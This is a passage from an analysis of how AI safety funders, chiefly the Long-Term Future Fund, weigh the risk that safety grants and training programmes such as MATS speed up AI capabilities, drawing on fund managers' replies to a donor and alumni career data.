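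Zhang told the donor he couldn't show that a gift would definitely do good, because it might not. He doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60% or 70% sure that an action would help, and said the most obvious way to fail was to advance capabilities more than safety. He thought the fund was more careful about this than most or all other large funders with similar aims. But he conceded that, because the fund also cares about other things, a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding such spillover could probably do better alone.

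He compared grantmaking to tossing many coins that are slightly weighted in the right direction. If a fund makes 100 grants, and each independently has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, the whole programme has about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm. Zhang warned that real grants aren't like this, because a few matter far more than the rest and many depend on the same beliefs. The chance falls to about 60% if one grant matters 50 times as much as each of the others, or if every grant relies on the same assumption, so that they all succeed or fail together.

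Funding a rival view reduces the danger of relying on one assumption, though by less when the two views' projects conflict.

Managers disagreed about how serious the problem was. Habryka was very worried and found the donor's fear plausible. He didn't think AI safety was a front, but he thought the labs and people in the effective altruism network had largely captured it and were using it to build their own influence. He tried to counteract this in the evaluations he did, but by then those were only a small minority of the total.

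A third manager, who worked at ARC Evals (now METR), had recently done more of the fund's AI safety grant evaluations than anyone else. This manager thought that safety grants had little spillover into capabilities. The manager argued that, apart from some early applied work on RLHF, nearly all the capability advances made by people from the safety community had come from people trying to advance capabilities, and that targeted research was perhaps ten times as effective as a lucky side effect.

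A rough calculation supports this for a typical grant. If all $400,000 had gone to research with that much spillover, it would have advanced capabilities about as much as $40,000 spent on them directly. Even using the lowest guess for AI investment in 2023, $200 billion, that amounts to about six seconds of extra progress, or two minutes if only a twentieth of the investment went to research. But this is an average, and it does not account for a rare success such as RLHF.

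Zhang worried about harm that would not appear in any grant budget. His examples of the community's worst effects on capabilities included that people concerned about safety founded DeepMind, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, their first funder. Because an introduction costs almost nothing, limiting each view's share of the money would not prevent one.

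Zhang thought his colleagues at the fund were more optimistic than the typical LessWrong reader about aligning AI with methods like those already in use, whether he weighted the managers equally or by their votes on alignment grants. He believed that, on most views, such methods have more spillover than other research. But he also thought the fund's opinions were in line with those of working safety researchers, and that the loudest people on LessWrong were more negative. AE Studio's results the following year fit that description, since its respondents expected much more hostility than they themselves expressed.

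The managers also disagreed about what more money would do. The ARC Evals manager suspected that a shortage of grants was pushing researchers into the labs, and knew of people interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a secure job near safety work. If so, a grant to an independent researcher can slow capabilities work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* later made a related argument, that the field needs funding independent of the labs because the labs increasingly influence the field.

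Zhang agreed while money was short. With a larger budget, he would also pay promising newcomers to learn skills, and he expected those grants to have more spillover. The harm per unit could therefore rise as a programme grows, whereas in the worked budget it stays at 8. A small budget for View A might then be nearly harmless by View B's standards, even if a large one was not.

### Where trained researchers go

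When AE Studio let each grant-funded respondent direct a $40 donation, 63 of the 93 people on its list chose AI Safety Camp or MATS, two programmes that bring newcomers into alignment research. Whether such programmes speed up AI depends on the jobs their participants take afterwards. MATS has published some of the best figures on this. In one analysis of its alumni, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities.

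That is 35 people in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Someone at MATS later gave a ratio of eight to one, from data that tracked alumni over time. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but the later one suggests that more alumni move to capabilities work as their careers go on. The same person guessed that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps every ten. Eight to one is far better than either of those ratios.

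Holders of View B would dispute what counts as a safety job. One critic of the MATS figures argued that alignment work should count as capabilities work if it improves current systems but won't carry over to much more capable ones. Suppose that, of every nine alumni, eight take safety jobs and one works on capabilities. Suppose also that, on the worked budget's scale, View B values each person's work at +10 if it is theoretical and −8 if it is capability-adjacent or plain capabilities work. The programme then does net good by View B's standards only if more than half of the eight do theoretical work. That seems unlikely, since MATS said in a comment on AE Studio's results that its applicants also preferred studying existing models to theory.

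In a discussion about programmes that recruit people to work on catastrophic risks, one participant argued that such recruiting had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done much more harm than good. Habryka found that plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames recruiting for the labs must also give it credit for the whole movement that now warns about AI. He was fairly confident that he could predict which programmes would turn out badly by whether they send people to places that reward building more powerful systems or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening.

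### Rules that funders follow

Fund managers mostly described judgement and discussion, not formal rules. Their practices still resemble some of the rules that theorists have proposed:

| Practice | Closest formal rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund managers vote on grants and weigh spillover against likely benefits | A single expected-value calculation | The managers don't state their estimates as numbers |
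| A manager warns colleagues that a grant could do harm | Votes against | The warning has no fixed weight |
| The fund turns down a grant for legal or public relations reasons | Veto | Other funders can still pay for the project |
| The fund applies a higher bar to policy work, according to a critic | Tax on opposed projects | The bar depends on the type of project, not on how many people oppose it |
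| Coefficient Giving funds worldviews roughly according to their credibility | Proportional split | Its four worldviews don't separate rival views of AI risk |

Zhang regularly flagged possible harms in grants and found that his colleagues took the warnings seriously. He thought perhaps none of his warnings had been about capabilities. Most were about risks such as a grantee's treatment of other people.

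Vetoes did stop a few grants he liked. For the most promising, one of the managers tried to connect the applicant with another funder. That is sensible when the only risk is to the fund's reputation. But if a fund vetoes a project because it might bring dangerous systems closer, sending the applicant elsewhere brings back the unilateralist's curse, because the project needs only one funder to approve it.

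Policy work may face a stricter test than research. A critic of the fund listed reasons that applicants had apparently been given for rejection, including that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant, and that a new group might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund came to dislike it. The critic also said that the fund's staff had acknowledged setting a higher bar for policy projects, though the critic conceded that the evidence was circumstantial. If the account is right, the fund is more cautious about the kind of work that holders of View B tend to favour. A holder of View A might welcome that, because a bad law is at least as hard to withdraw as a published method.

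No funder appears to have published a rule for what it will do when grants favoured by one view it supports are harmful according to another. In their replies to the donor, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did not mention limits on spillover or conditions on what grantees may publish. None of the practices in the table requires a grantee or a funder to repair harm, and the Long-Term Future Fund would have found that difficult in 2023. Zhang said the fund hadn't tracked its harmful grants well enough for him to name the ten worst, but was working on this. He suggested that donors look at its database of past grants and decide for themselves.
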